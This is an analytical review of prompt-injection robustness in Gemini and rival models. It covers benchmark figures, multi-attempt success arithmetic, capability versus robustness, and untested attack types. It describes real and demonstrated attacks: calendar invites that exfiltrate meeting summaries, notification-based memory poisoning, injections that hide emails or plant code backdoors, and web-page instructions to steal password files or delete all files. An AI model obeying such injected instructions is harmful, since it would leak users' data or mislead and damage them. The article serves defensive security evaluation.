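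Google probably trained both models on injection attacks, given what it wrote in April about hardening Gemini, but the published accounts are less specific than the 2025 report. The review describes Argon's training as standard supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, with details left vague to protect trade secrets. Help Net Security lists model training and resistance to prompt injection among Carbon's safeguards without explaining how they relate.

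By the end of November 2026, Google had added two more models, Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 4 Neon. On its Gemini 4 page, Google DeepMind compares Neon with rival models on 18 benchmarks, from coding to cybersecurity, but none measures resistance to prompt injection. It still describes Argon there as Google's most resilient model yet against these attacks, although Carbon had done better on Gray Swan's benchmark a month earlier.

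### What a result for the whole product would mean

Google ran Carbon's cybersecurity evaluations without guardrails, but it is unclear whether it also removed them for the injection benchmark. Guardrails can give a product a low attack success rate (ASR) even if the model inside it is vulnerable to injections. For example, if a filter stops 90% of attacks and a second, independent protection stops 90% of the rest, the product's ASR would be 1% even if the model followed every injection that reached it.

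Gemini's agent features, which let it browse websites and run code, have several protections against indirect prompt injection. Google's *How Gemini's defense-in-depth approach works* gives the example of a user who asks why last month's electric bill was $389. Gemini searches the user's email and the utility's website, and one of the emails might contain instructions to send the user's details to an outside link. Classifiers scan each email before it reaches Gemini's planner, which decides what to do next. If they miss the attack, checks in the model itself are meant to make Gemini treat the email as information and not as instructions. Fixed rules outside the model restrict which links Gemini can open, in case both fail.

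Another component, the Action Safety Agent, checks an action just before Gemini makes a change on a website or in a connected tool. It compares the action with the user's original request and the steps Gemini has taken so far, and asks the user to confirm anything with real-world impact. The User Instruction Classifier in the 2025 report worked on a similar principle.

The checks in the model have the same aim as adversarial fine-tuning, but Google doesn't explain how it built them. Before launch, its security teams hid injections in shared documents, emails and web pages. They tried to make Gemini leak private data through the browser, bypass confirmation prompts, reveal its system instructions or abuse its access to the sandbox, the isolated environment where it runs code. These goals are much more varied than stealing a passport number. Google doesn't report how often the attacks succeeded.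 It says only that it used the results to strengthen its defenses and build automated tests.

### Results from rival developers

OpenAI and Anthropic also publish prompt injection results for their models. Like Google, each company chooses its own tests and has a commercial interest in looking secure, so the results are a poor basis for ranking the companies.

VentureBeat illustrates the problem with two published results. OpenAI gave its GPT-5.5 model a robustness score of 0.963, where higher is better. Anthropic reported that attacks on its browser agent succeeded 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged. If OpenAI's score is the share of attacks that failed, only 3.7% succeeded against its model. But OpenAI used known attacks on a single kind of task, while Anthropic's attacker worked in 129 browser environments and adapted to what the model did. Each model might have scored very differently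 on the other company's test, and a company that tests its model more severely can easily look less secure.

OpenAI's results also suggest that newer models aren't always more resistant. Its earlier GPT-5.4-thinking scored 0.998, so on the same reading the share of successful attacks rose from 0.2% to 3.7%. Anthropic likewise disclosed that its new model did worse than Claude Opus 4.7 on attacks during coding tasks. Gemini's resistance could also have fallen between some versions, and a general claim of improvement wouldn't reveal it.

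Developers also differ in how much they publish about persistent attackers. According to an earlier VentureBeat article, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 includes scores on injection benchmarks but doesn't show how attackers' success rates change over repeated attempts.

### One attempt or many

The published figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro and later models count different things:

| Test | Model | What the figure counts | Result |
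|---|---|---|---|
| Google's email scenario | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Conversations in which the best trigger works | 63.8% |
| Public competition | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Attempts that succeed | 8.5% |
| Public competition | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Scenarios with at least one success | 100% |
| AI agent teams | Gemini 4 Argon | Scenarios with a success within 150 queries | 13% |
| AI agent teams | Gemini 4 Argon | Scenarios with a success within the full budget | 34% |
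| Gray Swan benchmark | Gemini 4 Argon | Attacks that succeed | 0.7% |
| Gray Swan benchmark | Gemini 4 Carbon | Attacks that succeed | 0% |

The two results from the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues describe the same attacks on the same model. Fewer than one attempt in ten worked, but people kept trying until they had beaten Gemini in all 37 scenarios. If every attempt has the same chance of success $p$, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

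$$P_k=1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p$ at 8.5%, this gives 59% after 10 attempts and 99% after 50. With $p$ at 0.7%, it gives 7% after 10 attempts and 50% after 100. So a model that resists more than 99% of attacks can still be unsafe if the attacker can keep trying.

Repeated attempts also narrow the gap between models. In the competition, an attempt against Gemini 2.5 Pro was 17 times as likely to succeed as one against Claude Opus 4.5. But attacks eventually succeeded against Claude in 13 scenarios and against Gemini in fewer than three times as many.

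Real attempts don't follow the formula exactly because some scenarios are harder than others, which makes repetition less useful. In an extreme case, an ASR of 0.7% could mean that attacks always work in seven scenarios out of 1,000 and never in the rest. The attacker would then gain nothing from another hundred attempts. The average would be the same if each attempt had a 0.7% chance in every scenario, so developers need to report success rates after different numbers of attempts.

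Attackers can also learn from their failures, which makes repetition more useful. The results for Argon suggest that the AI agents did. Their success rate rose from 13% within 150 queries to 34% within the full budget of 320. If each query had the same independent chance of success, the rate would have reached only about 26%, and less if some scenarios were harder than others. Chance may explain some of the gap between 26% and 34%.

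Anyone with access to Gemini can set up an inbox with invented emails, try hundreds of triggers on it and send the victim only the one that works best. A benchmark that averages over all its attacks doesn't account for this selection.

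## Does a more capable model resist injections better?

A more capable model doesn't necessarily resist injections better. In Google's tests, attacks sometimes worked better on a more capable Gemini than on a weaker one. Across models from different developers, the relationship between capability and resistance is weak, and its direction varies between tests. Capability does seem to help when something directs it toward security, such as a prompt that explains injections or more time to reason.

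### What Google claims

The first lesson Shi and colleagues draw is that "more capable models aren't necessarily more secure". They found that models with better instruction following are "in some cases easier to attack". They write that Gemini's general capabilities improved dramatically between early 2024 and May 2025, but its resistance to injections did not improve to match.

This could mean one of three things. The weakest claim is that capability doesn't guarantee robustness, which a single capable model that is easy to attack would prove. A stronger claim is that capability and robustness are unrelated, so knowing how capable a model is wouldn't help predict how often attacks on it succeed. Testing this would require many models. The strongest claim is that capability itself makes models less robust. Showing this would require making a model more capable without changing anything else,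 especially its security training.

Shi and colleagues state only the weaker claim as a general rule. They report "occasionally" seeing more capable models do worse, but don't say which versions of Gemini these were.

### How capability could make a model easier to attack

The passport attack needs two things from Gemini. It has to treat the email's instruction as one to act on, and it then has to find the number in the conversation and write a valid function call. The chance of success is therefore a product:

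$$P(\text{success})=P(\text{follows the injection})\times P(\text{carries it out correctly}\mid\text{follows})$$

Better instruction following and better use of long prompts raise the second factor. The first could rise or fall, because a more capable model might be more likely to follow any instruction or better at detecting that the injected one didn't come from the user.

Suppose a weak model follows 90% of injections but carries out only 40% of those correctly, while a strong model follows 60% and carries out 95% of those correctly. The attack success rate (ASR) is then 36% for the weak model and 57% for the strong one, so the strong model leaks more passport numbers even though it follows fewer injections.

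The same arithmetic explains why a low ASR can be misleading. Shi and colleagues warn against mistaking a model that can't follow instructions for a secure one. *AgentDojo* (2024), which introduced the tool-use test of that name, reported that more capable models tended to be easier to attack. It called this potentially unsurprising, since weak models often failed to achieve the attacker's goal even when the injection had worked.

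*Early Approaches to Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Prompt Injection Defense* (2025) describes experiments from 2022 that suggest the same. Attacks succeeded 24.28% of the time against the largest GPT-3 model and 7.85% against the much smaller GPT-2. But vulnerability didn't always increase with size, since the small GPT-3 model Babbage appeared more vulnerable than the larger Curie.

Google could measure the two factors separately by counting the responses in which Gemini tried to follow the injection but made a mistake, as when it emailed the attacker "PLACEHOLDER". Shi and colleagues don't report this count.

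### Three Gemini models without adversarial training

Google published results for three Gemini models in the email scenario with no defenses and no adversarial fine-tuning. In each case the attacker wanted a passport number:

| Search method | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor-Critic | 97.6% | 98.2% | 66.2% |
| Beam Search | 84.4% | 99.4% | 74.8% |
| TAP | 82.4% | 87.8% | 99.8% |
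| Mean | 88.1% | 95.1% | 80.3% |
| Most successful | 97.6% | 99.4% | 99.8% |

Within the 1.5 generation, all three attack methods succeeded more often against Pro, the more capable model. This fits the idea that greater capability can make a model more vulnerable, but the evidence is thin. The Actor-Critic gap is three conversations out of 500, and the TAP gap of 5.4 percentage points is smaller than the difference between Google's two Beam Search results for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Only the 15-point gap for Beam Search is clearly larger than that difference.

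From 1.5 Flash to 2.0 Flash, ASR fell for Actor-Critic and Beam Search but rose for TAP. The newer model would therefore look much safer in a test that used only Actor-Critic, but not in one that used only TAP, where it would look less safe. An attacker who used the best method succeeded almost every time against all three models, so greater capability gave users no protection from that attacker. With rates this close to 100%, though, the table couldn't have shown much of an increase even if greater capability had made the models more vulnerable.

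Comparing Gemini 1.5 with 2.0 is also a poor test of whether better instruction following makes a model easier to attack, because 2.0 Flash scored lower on helpfulness and instruction following. The lower score might explain why two of the attack methods became less effective, but not why TAP became more effective.

The lower rates for 2.0 Flash probably aren't due to difficulty carrying out the attack. TAP also found a trigger that made it email a password reset token in all 500 test conversations, and a model that can copy a token can copy a much shorter passport number. When the best Actor-Critic trigger failed in a third of conversations, it's more likely that Gemini didn't accept the instruction or that the trigger described the task badly.

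These three models are not a systematic series. Shi and colleagues used early versions of Gemini 1.5 and ran separate searches against each model, so some of the differences may come from luck in the searches. They don't compare the attack results with any measure of capability. Google has presumably collected enough results since early 2024 to make that comparison, but it hasn't published them.

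### Does capability explain TAP's success against Gemini 2.5?

Shi and colleagues also use capability to partly explain why TAP, which writes its triggers in natural language, kept so much of its success against Gemini 2.5. The paper *Gemini 2.5* gives a similar reason for why TAP succeeded more often against Gemini 2.0 than against 1.5. The idea is plausible because a model has to understand a role-play to be misled by it, whereas random tokens contain no story to understand.

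No experiment isolates the effect of greater capability, and Google published no results for a Gemini 2.5 without the injection training. TAP had already succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 Flash, so greater capability could hardly have raised that rate. If it helped the attack, it would have to do so by making the training less effective.

The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro count against the idea that a target's capability protects TAP from the training. TAP's ASR was lower against Pro (30.8%) than against the less capable Flash (53.6%). If the idea were right, TAP should also have benefited most from a more capable target, but its ASR fell by 57.0 points from 1.5 Pro to 2.5 Pro, compared with 36.8 for Actor-Critic and 35.6 for Beam Search.

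Google nevertheless concludes in the technical report that 2.5 Pro is less resilient than 2.5 Flash, and that Pro's capabilities "still constrain our mitigations". Pro was more vulnerable to Actor-Critic and far more vulnerable to Beam Search. But Beam Search relies on random tokens, so the argument about natural language doesn't apply to it.

The technical report explains the small Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's results in the opposite way, attributing its lower ASRs under Actor-Critic and TAP to lower capability rather than greater resilience. That doesn't explain why Beam Search succeeded more often against Flash-Lite than against 2.0 Flash. Google may be right about each model, but hardly any result could prove the explanation wrong if a weak model's low ASR is attributed to incompetence and a strong model's high ASR to its capability. A fair test would give several sizes of one model the same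 adversarial training and count separately the cases where a model tried to follow the injection but failed.

### When capability helps

Some of the best evidence that capability can improve security comes from Google's early tests on Gemini 1.5. One defense added a description of prompt injection to the prompt, along with example attacks and responses. Another was spotlighting, which marks the retrieved text as untrusted. With each defense in place, the success rates were:

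| Search method | 1.5 Flash, examples | 1.5 Pro, examples | 1.5 Flash, spotlighting | 1.5 Pro, spotlighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor-Critic | 89% | 14.6% | 3% | 33.4% |
| Beam Search | 74.2% | 8.8% | 0% | 3.4% |
| TAP | 62% | 8.8% | 0% | 8.6% |

The examples barely helped Flash against Actor-Critic but cut the attack success rate on Pro by 83.6 percentage points. Shi and colleagues think Flash made less use of the examples because it is the weaker model. If so, the same ability lets Pro follow both an attacker's instructions and a defender's.

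The layout of the prompt also mattered a lot. When the team placed a single example of a correctly handled attack after the email, Actor-Critic's success rate on Flash fell to 19.8%, not far above the rate on Pro. But this kind of placement made Flash's summaries worse.

With Spotlighting, the order reversed, and Flash resisted all three attacks better than Pro. This was probably partly because Flash couldn't handle the task, since it often returned nothing under the Actor-Critic and TAP attacks. That doesn't explain its advantage under Beam Search, where only 0.5% of its responses were empty.

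All of these attacks were static. In later adaptive attacks on Gemini 2.0 Flash in the calendar scenario, TAP succeeded against the in-context examples defense 98.4% of the time. Pro's 14.6% attack success rate might also have been higher under adaptive attacks.

A capable model can also reason for longer before it answers. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether this helps OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini resist attacks they had not been trained against. In the test closest to indirect injection, they gave the model a factual question and a web page that contained both the answer and planted instructions to output "COMPROMISED". As the model spent more computation on reasoning, the attack success rate fell to zero in most settings.

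Another of their experiments shows the effect of both factors in the product above, as greater capability first made the model easier to attack and then harder. The model had to solve math problems and ignore any text between two markers, where the attacker had placed many examples of wrong answers. In one version, the attacker wanted the model to give the right answer multiplied by seven. With very little reasoning, the attack failed, apparently because the model couldn't work out the pattern. With somewhat more reasoning, the attack succeeded more often, and with much more, its success rate fell toward zero.

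Zaremba and colleagues list four things a model needs to respond safely: it must separate the parts of its input, a safety rule must exist, the model must know the rule, and it must apply the rule to the case at hand. They limit their conclusions to the last. Gemini's weakness to injections begins with the first, because it doesn't perfectly separate instructions from data. Zaremba and colleagues also tried an attack that persuades the model to reason less, and o1-mini was considerably more vulnerable to it than o1-preview.

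*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) similarly reports that open-source reasoning models generally resisted prompt injection better with a larger reasoning budget. The researchers told the models explicitly how to behave, so this too is evidence about how well models apply a rule they already know.

Reasoning alone isn't enough to make a model resist injections. In the public competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst of the 13 models, although it was one of three with reasoning switched on. When the researchers replayed successful attacks on the open model Kimi K2, 30% worked with reasoning and 35% without it. That comparison may understate the benefit of reasoning, because participants had developed some of those attacks against the reasoning version.

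Shi and colleagues cite the work on o1 as preliminary evidence that capability and "intentional reasoning" can together improve robustness. They expect no improvement from capability alone in the short term.

### Comparisons across many models

They also write that researchers have made similar observations about safety, citing *Safetywashing* (2024) by Ren and colleagues. However, that paper compared dozens of models and mainly found that many safety benchmarks correlate highly with general capability and training compute, so more capable models tend to look safer on them. It supports Google only in a narrower result, noted by Zaremba and colleagues, that models trained with more compute were less robust on jailbreak benchmarks.

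Ren and colleagues' warning also matters here because a developer can present ordinary capability gains as progress in safety if a benchmark mostly tracks capability. A drop in ASR is good evidence of security work only if it is larger than the model's capability would predict, and nobody can reliably make that prediction for injections.

Early studies suggested that more capable models were more vulnerable. *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) compared attack success with people's ratings of each model on Chatbot Arena. Attacks tended to succeed more often on higher-rated models, with a correlation of 0.64 across all tasks (1 would be a perfect positive correlation). On code tasks the correlation was close to zero, perhaps because GPT-4, the most capable model, recognized some of the malicious code.

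*Raccoon* (2024) also found that models that follow instructions better were more susceptible, but to a different attack, in which the user tries to extract an application's hidden instructions.

In the competition, by contrast, more capable models tended to be slightly harder to attack. Dziemian and colleagues found a correlation of −0.31 between attack success and scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. With 13 models, the true value could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.74 and 0.29, so it is unclear whether the correlation is negative or positive. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science test, but attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often.

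Within the Claude family, the more capable models resisted injections better, though Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its raw capability. The replayed attacks succeeded 16% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of this gap must come from how the researchers chose the attacks, since they selected some for working on 2.5 Pro but none for working on 3 Pro.

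Even within one model family, the answer can depend on whether "more capable" means newer or larger. In *INFUSE* (2026), attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time against GPT-5, 12.6% against the newer GPT-5.4 and 8.4% against the small GPT-5-Nano. These results suggest that newer models resist injections better but larger ones resist them worse.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) tested 13 models on injections in web pages and found small models the most susceptible, at 4.2%, compared with 1.2% for large models and 0.6% for medium ones. The format of the page mattered more than size alone. Attacks worked best when the model received plain text. When it received HTML or the raw response from the website, it often failed before producing usable output. Some models warned the user about an injection and then followed it anyway.

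Two studies of Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, come closer to varying size alone. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) placed stray instructions in reference text and measured how often the model kept to its real task. Without step-by-step reasoning, the average pass rate fell from 66.0% for the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters) to 37.6% for the largest (235 billion). Reasoning restored some of the loss in sufficiently large models but didn't help in every case. This is the clearest case of larger size reducing resistance, but the instructions were distractions rather than optimized attacks.

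*Readable Before Actionable* (2026) tested the older Qwen-2.5 models with adversarial text and found no steady trend with model size. Among those that completed at least 90% of harmless tasks correctly, attack success rose to 47.0% at 7 billion parameters and then fell to 42.5% at 14 billion, though the researchers had compressed the larger model to fit their hardware. Llama 3.1 8B did equally well on harmless tasks, so general incompetence is unlikely to explain why attacks succeeded against it only 27.1% of the time. The two model families differed far more than the two sizes of Qwen did.

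### Which version of the claim holds up?

The evidence firmly supports Google's modest claim that capability doesn't guarantee robustness, but not a general rule that more capable models are easier to attack, because too many comparisons show the opposite. The claim that capability and robustness are unrelated is harder to judge, because a single correlation across developers mixes models with very different security training. It could hide a real effect if capability makes some models more robust and others less.

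The shift from 0.64 in 2023 to −0.31 in 2026 may partly reflect such training. If the developers of the most capable models also began to do the most security work, those models would look more robust even if capability itself still made attacks easier. The two studies also used different attacks and measures of capability, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

A higher capability score or a good result for the previous model therefore can't replace new tests. Shi and colleagues found that even the defenses often performed differently on Gemini 2.0 than on Gemini 1.5, and they recommend re-evaluating every new version.

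## What do Google's test scenarios leave unmeasured?

Google's published tests of Gemini 2.5 measure how often a hidden instruction makes the model leak a passport number through a single function call. They don't cover attacks that take several steps, stay close to the user's request, mislead the user without calling a function, or leave something in Gemini's memory. Other choices in the tests make attacks look more dangerous than they would be in normal use. The published success rates could therefore overstate or understate the risk to a user.

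### Two requests and one secret

The user always asks for a summary, using the words "Summarize my last email" in the email scenario and naming a meeting invite in the calendar scenario. The rest of the conversation varies but always contains the passport number, and the trigger is always plain text.

Shi and colleagues published new searches against Gemini 2.5 in only two of the twelve scenarios used for Gemini 2.0. They didn't run full searches with triggers in JSON, because earlier models had resisted those about equally well. They also report no new searches targeting social security numbers or password reset tokens. Tokens were the hardest secret to steal from Gemini 2.0, so Gemini 2.5 would probably have looked safer if Google had tested tokens instead of passport numbers.

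Google's full evaluation also covers many other functions, as well as attacks that trigger financial transactions. Shi and colleagues call the published results representative, but readers can't check this. The published results themselves range from 53.6% for the best email attack to 94.6% for the best calendar attack, and neither figure is much evidence of how Gemini would handle a payment tool. Gemini might resist attacks that move money more than attacks that edit a calendar event, or it might fail to flag a small transfer that reveals no private data.

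### Where the tests overstate the risk

The chance that one malicious email does harm depends on whether Gemini reads it, whether Gemini obeys it and whether anything then stops the action:

$$P(\text{harm})=P(\text{read})\times P(\text{obeyed}\mid\text{read})\times P(\text{not stopped}\mid\text{obeyed})$$

Google's tests measure the middle factor and set the other two to 1, since the trigger is always in the prompt and the product's safeguards are off. Suppose the attacker's email is the latest in the inbox only one in ten times the user asks for a summary, and the safeguards stop 90% of the resulting actions. The 53.6% would then fall to about 0.5%.

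The real values could be much worse for the user. An attacker can send several emails, or a calendar invite, which stays in place until the user asks about that day. The safeguards may also do worse than their average against attacks that fool Gemini, because an instruction ordinary enough to get past the model may get past a filter too.

Shi and colleagues also assume that no rate limit or monitoring restricts the attacker's queries. TAP needed 2,160 queries to find its best email trigger against Gemini 2.5. At Google's usual batch size of 25 to 50 conversations, that is 43 to 86 rounds of testing. If Google blocked an account after 100 suspicious queries, the search would end after two to four rounds.

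That would be less of an obstacle to someone who spreads the work over many accounts or writes the trigger by hand. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) demonstrated 14 attacks on Gemini's web and mobile apps and on Google Assistant. They argue that an attacker needs only an email or invitation with a simple prompt in its subject line, and no special hardware or machine learning expertise.

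Placing the passport number in the conversation also favors the attacker, since few real conversations contain one. But a user's inbox and files hold far more secrets than a conversation does, and an attacker can try to make Gemini look for them.

### Attacks with several steps

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cover only attacks that need one additional function call, and that real attackers might chain several. To steal a user's tax return, for example, a malicious email would have to make Gemini search the user's files, open the right one and send its contents to a stranger. If each step works 80% of the time once the previous one has worked, the whole attack succeeds 51% of the time. A longer attack has more chances to fail, but it can reach data the user never mentioned.

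A flaw in Google Calendar's connection to Gemini shows how data theft can be less straightforward than in Google's tests. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported the flaw in January, after the security company Miggo disclosed it. The attacker sent the victim a calendar invite with instructions in its description. Nothing happened until the victim asked Gemini a routine question about their schedule, which made Gemini read the relevant calendar entries, including the attacker's.

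Gemini then summarized the victim's private meetings, wrote the summary into a new calendar event and gave the victim a harmless reply, according to SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini*. TechRadar's *A Google Gemini security flaw let hackers use calendar invites* reported that, according to Miggo, the attacker could see the new event in many company calendars. Google confirmed the flaw and fixed it.

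Google's calendar scenario resembles Miggo's attack but leaves out what made the attack practical. In Google's test, the user asks about the attacker's own event, and the secret is one short number from the conversation. Miggo's attack didn't require the victim to ask about a particular event or to have typed in a secret. The stolen data was a summary of several meetings, which Google's scoring function couldn't have graded because it checks for one exact value. A test of this kind of theft would have to count the private facts that reached the attacker.

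Google counts an attack as successful whether or not Gemini's reply reveals it, and the published rates don't separate the two cases. The difference matters because a user who sees an ordinary answer has no reason to check for a theft, while one who reads "I have emailed your passport number" can at least report it.

### When the attacker wants something plausible

Any outgoing email is out of place in Google's email scenario, but in many real requests it is less clear which actions are out of place. In one scenario from the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. An injected instruction makes the assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so the user misses the deadline. The assistant sends no email, and marking an email as read is a normal part of checking an inbox.

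The same thing can happen when an AI agent writes software. In another example from the competition, an agent that is supposed to fix a bug instead inserts a backdoor, a hidden way into the program. The user asked it to edit code, so the edit itself isn't suspicious.

Attacks like these should be harder for Gemini to recognize than a request to email a passport number to a stranger. They also get around a rule against exposing private data, and the User Instruction Classifier is likely to miss them. Dziemian and colleagues made every harmful action in their competition fit the agent's task, but they didn't vary how closely it fit, so their results don't show how much of the attackers' success against Gemini 2.5 Pro came from plausible goals.

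### Harm without a function call

An injection can also do damage through Gemini's answer alone. Suppose a user asks for a summary of an email from their bank, and hidden text in the email makes Gemini add that the account is at risk and tell the user to call the attacker's phone number. Google's scoring function would give this attack a 0, the same score as an accurate summary, because Gemini made no function call.

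Nassi and colleagues included such cases. They grouped their attacks into five classes. In one, planted text changes Gemini's answers for the rest of a conversation, which they used to produce spam, phishing messages and disinformation. The other four change Gemini's long-term memory, misuse its tools, automatically launch other Gemini agents, or automatically launch other apps on the user's phone. With these, they deleted calendar events, opened the windows of an apartment and streamed video of the user through Zoom.

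Google may have chosen to test function calls partly because they are easier to score than false answers. A program can check whether an email contains E70034442, but it can't easily check whether a summary is misleading. Dziemian and colleagues had a language model grade the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on criteria such as concealment, and an attack had to score above 7 on each. They based that threshold on experience with earlier competitions and didn't tune it on their own data.

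### Harm that comes later

Gemini can save information about a user and apply it in later conversations. A malicious email might make it save a false address for the user's accountant. If the user asks Gemini months later to send the accountant documents, they could go to the attacker, even if the user has deleted the email. Google's test ends with Gemini's response to the email, so it would not detect this theft.

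Researchers at the security company SafeBreach demonstrated an attack that reached Gemini's long-term memory through notifications from messaging apps. SecurityWeek's *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications* gives the example of a driver asking the voice assistant to read out new messages. Gemini processed some text that it never read aloud, so the user had no chance to notice the instructions. The attack could also control smart home devices and make false messages appear to come from trusted contacts. SafeBreach reported it to Google in August 2025, and Google patched it that November by improving its content classifiers. OECD's *Google Gemini AI Vulnerability Exploited via Malicious Notifications on Android* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, records only demonstrations of the attack.

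These cases show which kinds of attack are possible against a complete product, and Google's published figures for Gemini 2.5 cover few of those kinds. None of the cases shows that the adversarial training failed. Nassi and colleagues reported their attacks in February 2025, when Gemini's assistants ran on models such as 2.0 Flash and 1.5 Pro, which hadn't been trained this way. SafeBreach and Miggo disclosed theirs later, but the news reports don't identify the model involved.

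In its response to Nassi and colleagues, Google listed more requests for user confirmation, stricter handling of links and better classifiers, but didn't mention any change to the model. Nassi and colleagues had rated 73% of the risks as high to critical. After these measures, they lowered their ratings to between very low and medium. This was their own assessment, using a scoring scheme borrowed from car security, so it is weaker evidence than a new round of attacks would have been.

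### Other languages and media

Most of Google's attacks were in English. Shi and colleagues ran one small test in other languages. They took the passport triggers that TAP had found against Gemini 2.0 without defenses, translated them into German, Spanish, French and Chinese, and measured the attack success rate again. The rate fell for 74% of the triggers, especially the most successful ones. Some of the weak triggers succeeded more often in translation, most of all in Chinese.

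Any change of wording would be expected to produce some of this pattern, because a trigger that works 99% of the time can hardly improve and one that works 5% of the time can hardly get worse. Translation also discards the exact phrasing that TAP found. The 74% may be based on very few triggers, since each search produced fewer than 20.

The test doesn't show that Gemini is safer in other languages, because it translated English triggers at the end of the search, whereas an attacker who writes Chinese would run the whole search in Chinese. Shi and colleagues present the result as a baseline, not a systematic study, and they didn't repeat it on Gemini 2.5. Of the three search methods, only Beam Search could produce tokens in any language, so the attacks used to train Gemini 2.5 were probably mostly in English too. Nobody outside Google knows whether the resistance Gemini 2.5 learned extends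 to Chinese.

A defense might not work equally well in every language. Spotlighting, one of the other defenses, inserted a special token after every eight characters of an email, and Shi and colleagues found that it worked mainly by breaking up the attacker's words. They expect it to do worse in Chinese and Japanese, where a single character can carry the meaning of a whole word.

Google also acknowledges that its published tests don't cover images or audio. A user might ask Gemini to enter the details of a photographed invoice into a spreadsheet, and the photograph might contain instructions in small print. A filter that scans only text would miss them, so Gemini would have to recognize that words in a picture are also data, not instructions to follow.

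### Human attackers

All the triggers behind Google's reported figures came from automated searches. People attack differently and can reuse an idea in different situations. In the competition, participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. For every model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so the participants hadn't run out of working attacks by the end. Some of their templates worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against several model families.

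Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are to a single-turn attack, because participants could read the conversation and knew exactly which function call they needed. "Upper bound" is slightly too strong, since a more skilled attacker could do better. But these advantages are a good reason not to use the competition's success rates to estimate what people would achieve in Google's email scenario.

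### What people hide on web pages

Actual attackers, at least on the public web, seem to be trying much simpler attacks. Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026), an April 23 post, describes a search for injections in Common Crawl, an archive that captures two to three billion web pages each month. Google first looked for typical phrases such as "if you are an AI". Most matches were harmless, because articles about prompt injection quote the same phrases. Google then used Gemini to check whether each suspicious passage belonged to the page's normal content, and people reviewed the results.

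Google sorted most of what remained into six groups. Its post included screenshots of some examples, two of which appear below as described in the captions of a Japanese news report, @IT's *Googleが20億のWebを分析 AIを狙う「間接的プロンプトインジェクション」の実態* (2026):

| Purpose | Example | What the AI would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prank | Invisible text asks assistants to behave like a little bird | Change its tone |
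| Guidance | An author asks for extra context in summaries | Add to its answer |
| Search manipulation | A company asks assistants to recommend it over others | Change its recommendation |
| Deterring AI agents | A page lures agents to another page that never finishes loading | Open a link |
| Data theft | A page asks for password files and login keys by email | Read files and send an email |
| Destruction | A page asks for the deletion of all files on the user's machine | Run a command |

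Only the data theft resembles Google's published tests of Gemini 2.5, and Google found few cases of it. Those cases were crude, and the post's example appears to be a website author's experiment. Google saw no significant use of the more advanced techniques that researchers published in 2025.

Shi and colleagues chose these scenarios because they wanted to measure the attacks most likely to do serious harm, and a stolen passport number is worse than an assistant tricked into chirping. But search manipulation can cost a user money, and companies have an obvious reason to try it. Some of the examples Google found seem to have come from automated marketing software. Such attacks need no function call or private data, so the published tests can't measure whether they work on Gemini.

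The scan's search for known phrases finds crude injections more easily than careful ones, which is probably why some of the injections looked crude. It might well have missed the instructions in Miggo's calendar invite, which could have passed for a user's request. The archive also leaves out pages that require a login, including most social media. It contains no private emails or calendar invites, the two channels in Google's tests, so the scarcity of data theft on web pages is weak evidence of what arrives in people's inboxes.

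Google found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. It gives no absolute numbers and doesn't say whether it adjusted for the size of the snapshots, which can differ by up to half. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, because AI systems are now more valuable targets and attackers can use AI agents to automate their work. The security company Forcepoint published its own evidence of injections on real websites the same week as Google, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

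### Which measurements would help most?

The easiest improvement would be for Google to publish the attack success rates it already has for each tool and goal in its wider evaluation, including financial transactions. Readers could then judge whether the email and calendar scenarios are representative.

The most valuable new test would use requests that require Gemini to send or change something, such as forwarding work emails, paying a bill or acting on a colleague's message. The retrieved content would contain an injection with a similar goal in half of the runs, and a legitimate instruction in similar words in the other half. Google would count the attacks that succeed and the legitimate tasks that Gemini completes. This would show whether Gemini can distinguish injections from legitimate instructions, and would provide the false-alarm rate missing from Google's report.

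To test attacks with several steps, Google could move the secret from the conversation to the user's files, then record how far each attack gets. It could then open a new conversation to check whether the attack had left anything in Gemini's memory. To test for misleading answers, a judge could compare Gemini's reply with the reply it gives when the same email contains no injection.

Skilled people should also attack these scenarios, in both Chinese and English, with a fixed number of attempts and without seeing the conversation. Google could then send the best triggers through the complete product and record whether each one fails because Gemini never reads it, the model ignores it, a filter blocks it or the user declines to confirm the action. The triggers would have to include those that already fool the model, since the other safeguards need to stop them.
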